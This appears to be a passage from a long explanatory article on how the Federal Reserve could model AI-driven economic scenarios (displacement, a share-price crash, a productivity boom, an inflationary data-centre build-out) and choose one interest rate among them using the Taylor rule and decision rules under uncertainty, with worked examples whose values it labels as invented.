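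The historical evidence behind the model is also weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in the past, and they call this a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

The task force may be less enthusiastic about AI than calling its leaders "true believers" suggests. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that large gains will not come until AI can do the vast majority of the slow tasks, while the risks may come sooner because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can be very costly.

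### Job losses and rehiring

Jones also helped write the three scenarios for 2030 in the table above with Anton Korinek and other economists at Anthropic. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how people see its effects, but the scenarios include a bleak one. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of office and other cognitive work, and the people it displaces have to look for jobs in other occupations. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main results.

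| By 2030 | Share of tasks AI does | Extra GDP | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | Almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% | Nearly 12% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet and links the extreme one to AI systems that improve themselves. Warsh's displacement scenario probably belongs between substantial and extreme. In the substantial scenario, AI adds more than a percentage point a year to growth, but unemployment of 4.6% is too low to match the "substantial labor market disruption" he described.

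The rise in unemployment depends on how many people lose their jobs and how long they take to find new ones. Suppose AI displaces two million people a year, and each needs ten months to find a new job. At any time about 1.7 million of them are out of work, which adds one percentage point to unemployment in a labour force of about 170 million. If they need only four months, it adds 0.4 points. If some of them stop looking for work, the official unemployment rate doesn't count them.

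The staff then set u* by deciding how much of the extra unemployment is structural, meaning it would remain even if demand for workers were strong. Job vacancies help them judge this. If unemployment rises while employers advertise as many jobs as before, the people out of work probably lack the right skills or live in the wrong places, and u* has gone up. If vacancies fall instead, employers want fewer workers, and lower interest rates could help. Money and Banking recommends a more careful version of this test, which the economists Regis Barnichon and Andrew Figura developed using data on how many people move into and out of work.

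The staff have no such data for a scenario that hasn't happened, so they have to assume a split. They could start with how quickly people who lost their jobs in earlier waves of automation found new ones, but office workers may find work faster or slower than factory workers did.

The split of income between workers and owners also matters. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, in an economy that is 32% larger. Workers would then receive $59.40 for every $60 they would otherwise have had, so the owners of capital would receive the whole gain and a little more. Richer people tend to save more of any extra income, so total spending would grow more slowly than output, which would tend to lower r*.

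Many economists doubt that unemployment will change this much. Money and Banking discusses a survey by Karger and colleagues, who asked economists what they expected under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The median unemployment forecasts barely differed between the scenarios, although the economists expected labour's share of income to fall several points further with rapid progress than with slow. They gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Disagreement about AI's effects on the economy accounted for about 16% of the variation in their GDP growth forecasts, roughly 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable AI would become. The Fed's staff would therefore learn more from studying how quickly companies adopt AI and how displaced workers find jobs than from trying to predict the next model's abilities.

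### From share prices to spending and investment

The staff can estimate the wealth effect of a fall in share prices by multiplying the wealth households lose by the change in their spending per dollar of lost wealth.

American households owned roughly $60 trillion of shares in late 2025, based on the Fed's financial accounts and counting shares held through funds and pension accounts. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek (2021) compared US counties where people owned many shares with counties where they owned few. They estimated that a one-dollar change in share wealth changes annual spending by about 3.2 cents. The effect is small partly because the richest tenth of households own most of the shares and can keep spending when share prices fall.

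If share prices fell by 30%, households would lose $18 trillion. If they cut their spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $580 billion a year less, or 1.8% of GDP. Most of the cut would come over the following year or two. By comparison, the seven largest US technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value on 23 July 2026, according to 冯. Even if American households had owned every share, the same calculation implies that they would cut their spending by less than 0.1% of GDP.

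Companies would cut back too. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, and investors who have lost faith in AI will pay less for a company that plans to build more data centres. Money and Banking calculates that investment in computers, software, and research and development was adding about one percentage point to GDP growth by early 2026. If this investment fell as much in a year as it had risen the year before, demand would be about 2% of GDP lower than if the boom had continued. Companies import much of the equipment, though, so foreign factories would bear part of the loss. If they bore half, American output would be about 1% lower.

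Together with the wealth effect, this would leave output about 2.8% below its previous path. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by half a point for each 1% of lost output, so it would go from 4.0% to about 5.4%. Tighter credit and lower spending by people who had lost their jobs would raise it further, while interest rate cuts would reduce it. A scenario with unemployment above 6% therefore needs lenders to cut back, or investment to fall much more, in addition to a 30% fall in share prices.

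### Running the scenarios through FRB/US

These calculations leave out most of the connections between parts of the economy. The Board's FRB/US model includes many of them, and anyone can download it from the Fed's website. Most of its several hundred equations are accounting relationships, such as the one that adds consumption, investment and other spending to get GDP. Around 60 describe how households, companies and investors behave, and Fed economists estimated them mainly from past US data.

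To run the disappointment scenario, the staff could start from the baseline forecast and raise the extra return investors demand for holding shares, which lowers share prices in the model. Household wealth falls, and people cut their spending over several quarters because the equations include delays. Companies sell less, so they hire and invest less. Unemployment rises and inflation slows a little. The federal funds rate then falls according to a policy rule, a formula based on inflation and unemployment. Lower rates support house prices, share prices and investment, which reverses part of the loss.

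The user also has to choose how people in the model form expectations. They can forecast from past patterns, or their expectations can match what the model will later produce. This choice makes a big difference in the shared boom. In the staff's 2019 productivity scenario, people saw the improvement and spent more right away. If they learned slowly, demand might lag behind supply and inflation might fall first.

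Slow learning is more realistic. According to a May 2026 speech on the New York Fed website, professional forecasters fully recognised the productivity shifts of the mid-1990s and mid-2000s only several years after they began. A standard statistical filter, which separates lasting changes from noise, was about as slow. Suppose a filter of this kind moves its estimate of the trend by 5% of each quarter's surprise. If productivity growth rose by one percentage point, the estimate would rise by only about 0.2 points after a year and less than 0.5 points after three years.

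FRB/US is less suited to modelling AI than an ordinary recession. Trend productivity is an input, so the staff would have to calculate the feedback from research to growth that Jones and Tonetti describe separately and enter the result. The production side keeps labour's share of income stable in the long run, so the model won't generate a fall from 60% to 45% on its own. It also has no separate data-centre developers or private lenders, so it wouldn't capture a chain of defaults among them. The staff can adjust for all of this by hand, but the more they adjust, the more the results depend on their assumptions instead of the model.

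They also can't re-estimate the equations for an economy with widespread AI, because the data don't exist yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four Board economists, found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity had been small so far. Robert Lucas identified a deeper problem in 1976. People change their behaviour when policy or the economy changes, so relationships that held in the past can break down just when policymakers rely on them. For example, an office worker who fears being replaced might save more while still employed and well paid, which past data on spending and income would not predict.

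A sensible approach would be to use a small specialised model for each mechanism and FRB/US for the rest. For displacement, a model of job search could supply the path of u*, and FRB/US could then calculate spending and inflation. The staff combined models in a similar way during the pandemic. The Fed has not disclosed which models it is using for Warsh's exercise, so it is unknown whether the staff are doing this for AI.

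### Numbers for a worked example

The invented values below describe the economy two years ahead in each of Warsh's three scenarios and in a fourth, in which data centre construction keeps inflation high. They do not come from the Fed, and nobody has run them through FRB/US.

In the shared boom, r* is high because companies want to invest and households save less, since they expect higher incomes. In the displacement scenario, unemployment is 5.2%, a point above what u* was before AI displaced anyone. Half of that point is structural, so u* rises from 4.2% to 4.7%. Companies still want to invest, but r* is half a point lower than in the boom because less of the income goes to workers.

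In the disappointment scenario, investment and share prices have fallen. Unemployment is 6.2%, which assumes that lenders have also cut back. None of the rise is structural, which may be too optimistic if laid-off data-centre builders and software engineers can't easily move to other work. Weak demand pulls inflation below 2%, and r* is low because companies have little reason to borrow.

The inflationary build-out has the same unemployment as the shared boom, but inflation is 1.5 points higher. Carollo and colleagues found that price rises linked to AI, including for memory chips and possibly some software, were already large enough to raise overall inflation. They thought prices for data-centre inputs might keep rising for a time. The fourth scenario assumes that these increases continue and spread to other prices.

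| Invented values, two years ahead (percent) | Inflation | Unemployment | u* | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared boom | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Displacement | 2.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Disappointment | 1.6 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| Inflationary build-out | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

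## Working out the interest rate each scenario calls for

In 1993 the Stanford economist John Taylor showed that a simple formula, now the best-known policy rule, closely matched the Fed's decisions since 1987. The FOMC has never been required to follow it, and members disagree about how much attention it deserves. But it is useful for comparing scenarios because the same formula applies to each one, so any difference between the results must come from the assumptions.

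### The Taylor rule

In the version that uses unemployment, the rule is

rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + (u* − unemployment)

The first two terms add inflation back to the neutral rate. The third term adds half a point for each point of inflation above the Fed's 2% target. The last term subtracts one point for each point of unemployment above u*. Taylor originally used output instead of unemployment and gave it a weight of one half. Since losing 1% of output usually raises unemployment by about half a point, a weight of one on unemployment has much the same effect.

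Inflation appears twice in the formula, so an extra point of inflation raises the suggested rate by 1.5 points. If the Fed raised the rate by only one point, the inflation-adjusted cost of borrowing would not change, and people would have no new reason to spend less.

In the worked example's shared boom scenario, inflation is on target and unemployment is slightly below u*, so the rate is 2.0 + 2.0 + 0 + 0.2 = 4.2%. The table shows the same calculation for all four scenarios.

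| Invented values, two years ahead (percent) | r* | Inflation | 0.5 × (inflation − 2) | u* − unemployment | Suggested rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared boom | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Displacement | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Disappointment | 0.75 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0.15 |
| Inflationary build-out | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 5.95 |

The highest and lowest rates are almost six points apart. The Fed's current range of 3.75% to 4.00% is closest to the rate for the shared boom, which is a little higher. The build-out scenario has the same unemployment as the boom, but its inflation is 1.5 points higher, which adds 2.25 points to the interest rate, and its lower r* subtracts half a point.

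Some economists prefer a rule that gives unemployment twice the weight. With these invented numbers, the rates for the boom and the build-out would rise by only 0.2 points. The rate for displacement would fall to 2.5%, and the rate for disappointment would be −1.85%. The choice of rule therefore matters most in the scenarios with high unemployment.

### Job losses that rate cuts can't reverse

The interest rate for the displacement scenario depends heavily on u*. The worked example treats half of the extra percentage point of unemployment as structural, but other assumptions are equally defensible.

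| Displacement, invented values | u* | Suggested rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the extra unemployment is structural | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Half of it is structural | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| All of it is structural | 5.2% | 3.5% |

The number of people out of work is the same in every row. In the first row, lower interest rates would help, because employers would hire these people if customers spent more. In the last row, lower rates would still raise spending, but employers would compete for the skilled workers they already can't find, pushing up wages and prices.

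Suppose the committee assumes a u* of 4.2% when the true figure is 5.2%. It sets the rate a full point too low, and unemployment stays above its estimate of u*, which looks like a reason to cut again. The economist Athanasios Orphanides found that the Fed made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when officials thought the economy had much more spare capacity than it did. Overestimating u* leaves people unemployed when lower rates could have helped them. Some of them may lose skills or give up looking for work, and unemployment that began as a shortage of demand can then become structural.

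Displacement could also lower inflation, which the example holds at 2%. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) discusses an "AI slump" modelled by the economists Fornaro and Wolf, in which automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it, and the weaker spending pulls inflation below target. If inflation in the displacement scenario were 1.5%, the suggested rate would be 2.25% instead of 3.0%. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's own model, inflation rises at first because companies have to spend heavily on training and reorganisation before they can automate.

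### Why a productivity boom may not mean lower rates

Before he became chair, Warsh argued that AI was a reason to cut interest rates. In a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, he predicted that AI would do a lot to hold inflation down and rejected the idea that inflation comes from an economy growing too fast.

AI could hold inflation down by lowering companies' costs. If wages rise by 4% a year and output per hour by 2%, the labour cost of each product rises by about 2%. If output per hour rises by 3% instead, that cost rises by about 1%, and competition should force companies to pass some of the saving on to customers. For each percentage point that inflation falls, the interest rate given by the Taylor rule falls by 1.5 points.

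In November 2026 Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, made two points that count against this argument, one of them about timing. He told a conference in Brazil on 19 November that optimism about AI was already increasing investment in data centres and computing equipment, which was pushing up demand and inflation. Productivity might lower inflation, but only "in the future", according to Schneider's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (2026). Six days earlier he had said that AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026).

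Employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, told Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, that they couldn't hire heating and air-conditioning technicians because data centres had taken them all (Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026)). That leaves fewer technicians for work such as repairing school boilers now, even if the servers raise productivity by 2030.

Jefferson also said in his 13 November speech that lasting productivity growth would raise r* by making companies want to borrow more. Under the Taylor rule, the interest rate rises by the same amount as r*.

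If AI lowers inflation by one point and raises r* by one point, the rule's suggested rate falls by half a point. If inflation falls by only half a point and r* still rises by one, the suggested rate rises by a quarter of a point. The two effects cancel when inflation falls by two-thirds as much as r* rises. They may not last equally long. Once wages catch up with productivity, labour costs stop holding inflation down, but r* stays higher for as long as people expect faster growth.

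Warsh now agrees with much of the first point. At a forum in Bangkok in October, he said AI investment was stimulating demand for the moment and that he was confident a boost to supply would follow (EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026)). By then the FOMC had raised rates once under his leadership. He has not withdrawn his long-run prediction about inflation or said how far he thinks r* might rise.

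### Expected and unexpected gains

Whether the boom calls for a higher or lower rate also depends on whether people expect it. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, modelled an economy divided into industries, with an estimate of each industry's exposure to AI. In their model, AI raised output, consumption and investment whether or not people anticipated it, but inflation fell at first if the gains came as a surprise and rose immediately if people fully expected them.

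Expectations matter because a household can spend a pay rise before it arrives, but a company can't sell goods it hasn't yet produced. Spending therefore grows before supply when everybody expects the gains from AI, and after it when nobody does. In a later policy brief, *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (2024), Aldasoro and colleagues add that demand also depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, so a boom with slow rehiring should be less inflationary.

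Goolsbee took up the distinction in May 2026, and the Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) describes the model behind his argument. In the model, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than usual for ten years, and the central bank follows a Taylor rule that it updates whenever r* changes. If the growth surprises people every year, the interest rate is about 0.75 points lower than usual during the surge. If they know about all ten years from the start, it is about 0.5 points higher than usual.

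Inflation falls by about the same amount in both cases, so nearly all of that 1.25-point difference comes from r*. Households that know they will be richer try to spend some of that future income now. The economy can't yet produce the extra goods, and a higher interest rate gives households a reason to wait.

This seems to contradict the BIS result that expected gains raise inflation. The central bank's behaviour may explain at least part of the difference. When the Chicago economists assumed that the bank ignored the change in r* and reacted only to actual inflation and overheating, inflation rose in their model too. The bank then had to raise rates further than if it had acted at the start.

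Goolsbee therefore wants the Fed to worry about optimism. "The bigger the hype about future productivity, the more rates may need to rise," he said in remarks for a Bank of Japan conference in May, according to Reuters. He added that an oil shock or other supply problem would make matters worse. On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, he said that people who received a trillion dollars of wealth would spend it, and that this spending and data-centre construction could "easily overheat the economy" (Schneider (2026), in *Goolsbee says the Fed's job right now is to keep AI surge*). Goolsbee has no vote in 2026 but will have one from January 2027.

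Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who appeared with Goolsbee in May, thinks such wealth effects are small. If people spend 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth, the estimate used earlier for a crash, an extra trillion dollars adds $32 billion a year to spending, or about 0.1% of GDP. One share sale won't overheat the economy, because that would take a rise of many trillions of dollars across the stock market, on top of the construction boom.

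Waller also doubted that households behave as they do in the model. People get used to their spending and change it slowly, and many spend whatever they earn because they can't borrow against future income. The Chicago Fed economists added both features, making about a third of households unable to save or borrow, and the interest rate still rose when people expected the gains. It rose even when 99% of households couldn't save or borrow. This supports the direction of the result more than its size, because the few households that can save determine r* in such a model, and real households may plan much less carefully than those few do.

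Investors have paid for data centres, so they clearly expect something from AI, and the fully unexpected case describes 2026 poorly. But expectations probably vary from person to person. A shareholder may count on a boom while an office worker saves more for fear of losing a job. In May, Axios asked whether the present is more like 1995, when few people had recognised the internet boom, or 1999, when almost everybody had.

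### If the gains never arrive

Two St. Louis Fed papers by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan describe an economy in which optimism ends in disappointment, but they reach different conclusions about inflation. In the first, *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), people get news that productivity will jump in a year. They start spending, inflation rises, and the central bank raises rates. If the jump comes, supply grows and the bank can cut rates. If it doesn't, growth drops sharply but inflation stays high, because the earlier demand pressure persists and the extra capacity never appears. The central bank then keeps rates above normal even though the economy is stagnant.

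In the later paper, companies have to train workers and reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. Economists treat this preparation as investment in "intangible capital". When the promised improvement in the technology doesn't come, companies find that they have prepared too much and cut this investment. Workers earn and spend less, output falls, and inflation drops below target.

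The invented disappointment scenario, with inflation of 1.6%, follows the second pattern. If inflation were 3.0% and everything else stayed the same, the rate would be 0.75 + 3.0 + 0.5 − 2.0 = 2.25%, more than two points higher than in the table. The Fed could still cut from today's level, but by much less than people usually expect in a slump. Staff should probably run the scenario with both inflation rates, especially if inflation is already high when the crash begins.

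The later paper also addresses the objection that raising rates during the boom could make credit more expensive and so delay the productivity gains that would bring inflation down. In the model, a technology that could eventually raise productivity by 1% leads companies to increase their intangible investment by about 7% straight away. Measured productivity falls by about 0.4% because employees are reorganising instead of producing goods, and total hours of work rise by 1.4%. If the central bank fights inflation more aggressively, hours rise by only 0.6% and inflation is about 0.2 percentage points lower, but companies adopt the technology almost as quickly.

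This result assumes that companies get little from AI without the preparation, so they pay for it even when credit is expensive. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan support this assumption with data on loans from large US banks. Since early 2023, credit for investment has grown about 6% more for companies in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, although the suppliers' loan rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. Strong demand for the suppliers' products could explain both facts, so the data don't show that higher rates had no effect. The data also describe suppliers of AI equipment, while a dentist's office or small factory that wants to adopt AI may be more sensitive to the cost of a loan.

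### How far the neutral rate might rise

In her March 2026 speech on three productivity scenarios, Philadelphia Fed president Anna Paulson linked each scenario to a long-run federal funds rate, which applies when inflation is 2% and the economy is at full employment. Subtracting the 2% gives the neutral real rate, r*. The last column uses each scenario's r* in the invented shared boom, with no other changes.

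| Productivity growth in the long run | Long-run federal funds rate | r* | Rate in the invented boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: back to 1–1.5% a year | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Medium: about 2.25%, after a surge of three to five years | 3.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| High: noticeably above 2.25% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.7% |

Even Paulson's high scenario has a lower r* than the 2.0% in the worked example. The example could be too high, or r* could be higher during an investment boom than it is in the long run. Using Paulson's figure would put the rate for the boom slightly below today's range instead of slightly above it. A half-point difference in r* therefore determines whether the next move is a cut or an increase, and economists can't measure r* that precisely.

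Paulson took the figures from the committee's projections. The middle estimate of the long-run rate among FOMC participants rose from about 2.5% before the pandemic to 3.1% in March 2026, and the spread between their estimates roughly doubled. Private forecasters have also raised their estimates, but they agree with one another as much as before or more, even though their forecasts of productivity growth vary widely. Paulson suggested that this agreement could affect how markets respond to news. For example, if most investors plan for a neutral rate near 3%, evidence for a rate of 3.5% could suddenly raise long-term borrowing costs.

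For now, Paulson cares more about inflation than about picking the right scenario. If growth surged because of efficiency gains, the Fed could leave rates alone. If it surged because the economy was overheating, leaving rates alone would let inflation build. Officials wouldn't know at the time which was happening. With inflation at 2%, she would be more comfortable waiting to find out. But it was 2.8% in March and had been above target for years, so she would give more weight to the risk of overheating. High unemployment would give the Fed more room to wait.

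Goolsbee and Paulson differ on what would justify a rate increase. If inflation started from 2%, Paulson would be willing to wait for evidence that it was rising. Goolsbee considers waiting a mistake because, in the Chicago model, expected productivity gains raise r* before they show up in prices. High inflation makes both officials cautious in late 2026, so their positions are easy to confuse, but they would vote differently if inflation returned to target while AI shares kept rising.

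The evidence that AI is already raising r* is weaker than the theory. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the investment company PIMCO, examined how the bond market reacted to large AI model releases since 2023. Long-term yields tended to fall around major AI news, both before and after adjusting for inflation, which suggests that investors lowered their estimates of the neutral rate. They may expect job losses to make people save more, or expect AI to do little for growth. Reactions over a few days can also reflect other news. Still, anyone who says that AI optimism has already pushed r* up should be able to explain why bond investors have not reacted that way.

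Other parts of the economy can offset the effect too. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), the surge in data-centre investment was pushing rates up, but weaker housing investment was cancelling this out for the time being. High interest rates may be causing part of the housing weakness. If families build fewer houses because mortgages cost more, that frees up money, electricians and copper for data centres.

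### What the rule leaves out

The Taylor rule doesn't account for the delay before rate changes take effect. Because of that delay, a committee that waits for unemployment to reach 6.2% before cutting has waited too long. The rates in the worked example are where policy should be in two years, so the FOMC would have to start moving well before then. Getting from the middle of today's range to 0.15% would take about 15 quarter-point cuts, or almost two years at one cut per scheduled meeting. The Fed can move faster in an emergency, as it did in March 2020, when it cut rates by 1.5 percentage points within two weeks.

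Fed economists often use a version of the rule that moves the rate gradually, commonly 15% of the way to the suggested level each quarter. If the rule called for 0.15% from the start, the federal funds rate would still be 2.1% after one year and 1.2% after two. Gradual changes avoid overreacting to a few months of odd data, but in a crash they leave rates too high for a long time.

A rule can also produce a rate that the Fed can't set. The FOMC has never taken its target range below 0% to 0.25%, partly because people could hold cash instead of accepting negative interest. The disappointment scenario's rate of 0.15% is already at that limit. If unemployment were one percentage point higher, at 7.2%, the formula would give −0.85%. The Fed would then have to buy bonds to lower long-term rates, or promise to keep short-term rates low. In 2000 David Reifschneider and John Williams, now president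 of the New York Fed, proposed that after hitting the limit, the central bank should keep rates below the rule's level long enough to make up for the cuts it couldn't make.

The third omission is financial stability. The formula gives 4.2% for the shared boom whether technology companies pay for data centres out of profits or with short-term loans. Yet the loans make a crash more dangerous, and low rates could encourage more of this borrowing. Raising rates is also risky. In the build-out scenario, the rate rises to 5.95%, about two points above today's, so a developer with $10 billion of floating-rate debt would pay roughly $200 million more a year in interest. If enough developers defaulted, raising rates to control inflation could bring on the disappointment scenario, in which the same formula gives a rate close to zero.

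## Setting one rate when the scenarios disagree

Warsh said in San Francisco that wider use of AI has "important implications for monetary policy", according to Inquisitr. The FOMC has to respond to all of them with one target range. In the worked example, the Taylor rule with invented inputs gives a rate of 4.2% for the shared boom, 3.0% for displacement, 0.15% for disappointment and 5.95% for the inflationary build-out. Any rate the committee picks will be wrong in at least three of these scenarios.

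To compare its options, the committee needs a measure of how much each error matters, which economists call a loss function. *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), a background paper for the FOMC's 2025 strategy review, uses a common one that squares inflation's distance from 2% and unemployment's distance from its long-run level, then adds these up over time. A simpler version squares the gap between the interest rate the committee chose and the rate that would be best in each scenario, so a three-point miss is nine times as bad as a one-point miss.

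### Averages and worst cases

If the committee is willing to give each scenario a probability, it can choose the rate that minimizes the probability-weighted total loss. With squared losses, that rate is the probability-weighted average of the scenarios' rates. Equal weights on Warsh's three scenarios give (4.2 + 3.0 + 0.15) / 3 = 2.45%. Adding the build-out scenario and weighting all four equally raises the rate to 3.33%.

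Equal weights assume a one-in-three chance of a crash, which is a strong assumption even though the weights look neutral. If the members instead agreed on 40% for the boom, 20% for displacement, 15% for disappointment and 25% for the build-out, the average would be 3.79%. These weights are invented too.

A committee that refused to assign probabilities could use minimax regret, which means choosing the rate whose worst shortfall from the best choice in each scenario is smallest. If members measure the shortfall as the gap between the chosen rate and the right one, the answer is halfway between the scenarios' highest and lowest rates. For Warsh's three scenarios, that midpoint is 2.18%, about two points from the right rate in both the boom and the crash. Including the build-out raises the midpoint to 3.05% and the largest gap to 2.9 points.

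| Invented example | Warsh's three scenarios | With the build-out added |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.45% | 3.33% |
| Weights of 40, 20, 15 and 25% | 3.07% | 3.79% |
| Minimax regret | 2.18% | 3.05% |

The 3.07% comes from scaling up the first three weights so that they total 100%.

Adding the build-out scenario raises the rate by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points in every row, or roughly three increases of a quarter point, even though nobody's view of the other scenarios has changed. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore has a lot of influence over the rate. A committee that used only Warsh's three scenarios would lean towards lower rates without ever having argued about inflation.

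Minimax regret depends entirely on the two most extreme scenarios. Displacement could call for 1% or 4% and the answer would still be 3.05%. But if the crash came with 3% inflation, disappointment would call for 2.25% and the answer would rise to 4.1%. If inflation in the build-out reached 5% instead of 3.5%, that scenario would call for 8.2% and the answer would rise to almost 4.2%. A worse crash would hardly lower the answer below 3.05%, because the rate for disappointment is already about as low as the Fed can go. This sensitivity is a serious weakness, since Herbst and colleagues found that even the staff's most accurate scenarios often predicted a major event but got its size wrong.

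The weighted average is steadier. The best rate under displacement ranges from 2.5% to 3.5%, depending on how much of the extra unemployment is structural, but with a 20% weight this moves the average by only 0.2 points. Choosing the average does depend on squaring the errors. If a four-point error were only four times as bad as a one-point error, the best choice would be the weighted median, 4.2%, and the small chance of a crash would no longer pull the rate down.

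The scenario rates describe where policy should be in two years, so none of these figures is a recommendation for December, even an illustrative one. The 3.79% figure is close to today's range only by coincidence.

### Waiting for evidence

The calculation also assumes that the committee chooses a rate only once, although it meets eight times a year and can change the rate as it learns more.

Suppose investment in data centres falls for two quarters, and such a fall is three times as likely in the disappointment scenario as in any of the others. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the chance of disappointment rises from 15% to about 35%. The weighted average rate then drops from 3.79% to 2.95%.

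The prospect of better information changes today's decision only when some mistakes are harder to undo than others. If the committee could reverse every mistake quickly and completely, its best first choice would still be to set the weighted average rather than wait, and learning more would just shorten the time it spent at the wrong rate. But a later rate cut will not revive a lender that high rates have already bankrupted, and an increase may come too late if workers and companies have got used to 4% inflation.

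Garga and colleagues simulated a policymaker that learns from incoming data, using a version of the FRB/US model in which inflation starts high and unemployment low. The policymaker initially thinks a recession is very likely, but none comes, and it learns this only gradually. At first it sets the interest rate below the path that would be best if it were certain there would be no recession. Later it has to raise the rate above that path to make up for having been too loose. Averaging the recession and no-recession paths could not have produced this result, because a weighted average always lies between the two.

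A committee could also try to learn faster by deliberately changing the rate, for example to find out whether AI companies invest less when borrowing gets more expensive. According to Garga and colleagues, research on this kind of experiment has mostly found small benefits, and a failed experiment with the federal funds rate affects everyone with a floating-rate loan.

### How much caution uncertainty justifies

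If the economy responds to interest rates in fixed proportion and policymakers' losses grow with the square of the distance from their targets, the best policy is the one that suits the average outlook, however wide the range around it. Economists call this certainty equivalence. The average has to include the unlikely outcomes, weighted by their probability. The Fed's baseline is the most likely path rather than the average, so when the main danger is a crash, a committee that sets policy by the baseline will keep rates too high even in this simple case.

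Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed what changes when the central bank doesn't know how strong its own tool is. Suppose it wants to close a gap, such as inflation that is one point too high. The best change in the interest rate is

(gap / average effect of a one-point change) × 1 / (1 + v²)

where v is the typical error in the estimated effect, as a fraction of the effect. If a one-point increase lowers inflation by half a point on average, a bank that was sure of this would raise the rate by two points. If the typical error is half the size of the effect, v is 0.5 and the best increase is 1.6 points. If the error is as large as the effect, the best increase is one point. A bigger move also magnifies the error, so at some point it is better to leave inflation slightly too high than to risk a large overshoot.

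The Fed has reason to take this advice on AI because nobody knows how much a rate increase would slow data-centre construction. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the result over time and finds that the central bank should move gradually towards its goal.

Brainard's result applies to uncertainty about the effect of policy, though people often treat it as a general case for going slowly. Garga and colleagues describe situations in which uncertainty calls for a stronger response. If officials are unsure how much past inflation feeds into future inflation, a weak response to high inflation risks years of above-target inflation. It can also unsettle expectations, because people who look ahead will anticipate it. Brainard's advice is therefore least convincing in the build-out scenario, where inflation is already 3.5%.

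Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, described a different kind of caution, which he called risk management, in his speech *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2004). Under this approach, the central bank considers how likely each outcome is and how much damage it would do, and may act against an unlikely danger if the damage would be severe enough. After Russia defaulted in 1998, the FOMC cut rates three times although the American economy was growing well. In June 2003 it cut the federal funds rate to 1%, largely as insurance against deflation, which it thought unlikely but hard to cure. In December 2004 remarks reproduced by the research firm Wrightson, Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, said that concern about low-probability events was the one important practical difference between this approach and the forecast-based policies in most research.

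Warsh used similar language in San Francisco, where he said that AI's risks, "if overlooked, can be highly disruptive and economically costly", as Rugaber reports. In the worked example, if members think that a given miss does twice as much harm in a crash as in the other scenarios, the best rate falls from 3.79% to 3.32%, although the probabilities are the same. But some members worry just as much about inflation becoming entrenched. If misses in the build-out also count double, the best rate goes back to 3.79%.

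Risk management is a clear guide only when one danger is much worse than its opposite. In 2003 inflation was low and deflation was the obvious danger. In late 2026 the committee has reason to fear both a crash and persistent inflation, and guarding against one makes the other worse. Guarding against a one-sided danger can also do harm. John Taylor and others later argued that low rates after 2001 fed the housing boom, although Bernanke disputed this.

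The Fed can raise rates as much as it needs to fight high inflation, but it runs out of cuts near zero. The risk of reaching zero is therefore a reason to set rates somewhat lower than the average outlook suggests. This argument is weaker with the federal funds rate near 4% than it was in 2015, when the rate was almost zero. It still applies to some extent, because the Fed would use every available cut if AI disappointed.

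Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed robust control for policymakers who have a model but don't fully trust it. The policymaker imagines an opponent who shifts the model's probabilities to do as much damage as possible, but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the shift. The policymaker then chooses the policy that performs best against this opponent.

A simplified version of robust control works for the four scenarios. The opponent multiplies each scenario's weight by e^(squared miss / θ), where θ (theta) represents how much the committee trusts its own weights, and then rescales the weights to total 100%. With θ at 10, weights of 40, 20, 15 and 25% become 28, 13, 28 and 31%, and the best rate falls from 3.79% to 3.43%. With a very large θ, the best rate stays at 3.79%. As θ approaches zero, it approaches the minimax result of 3.05%. Robust control therefore suits a committee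 that has some idea of the probabilities but is afraid of relying on them. However, somebody has to choose θ, and the result still depends on which bad scenarios are on the list.

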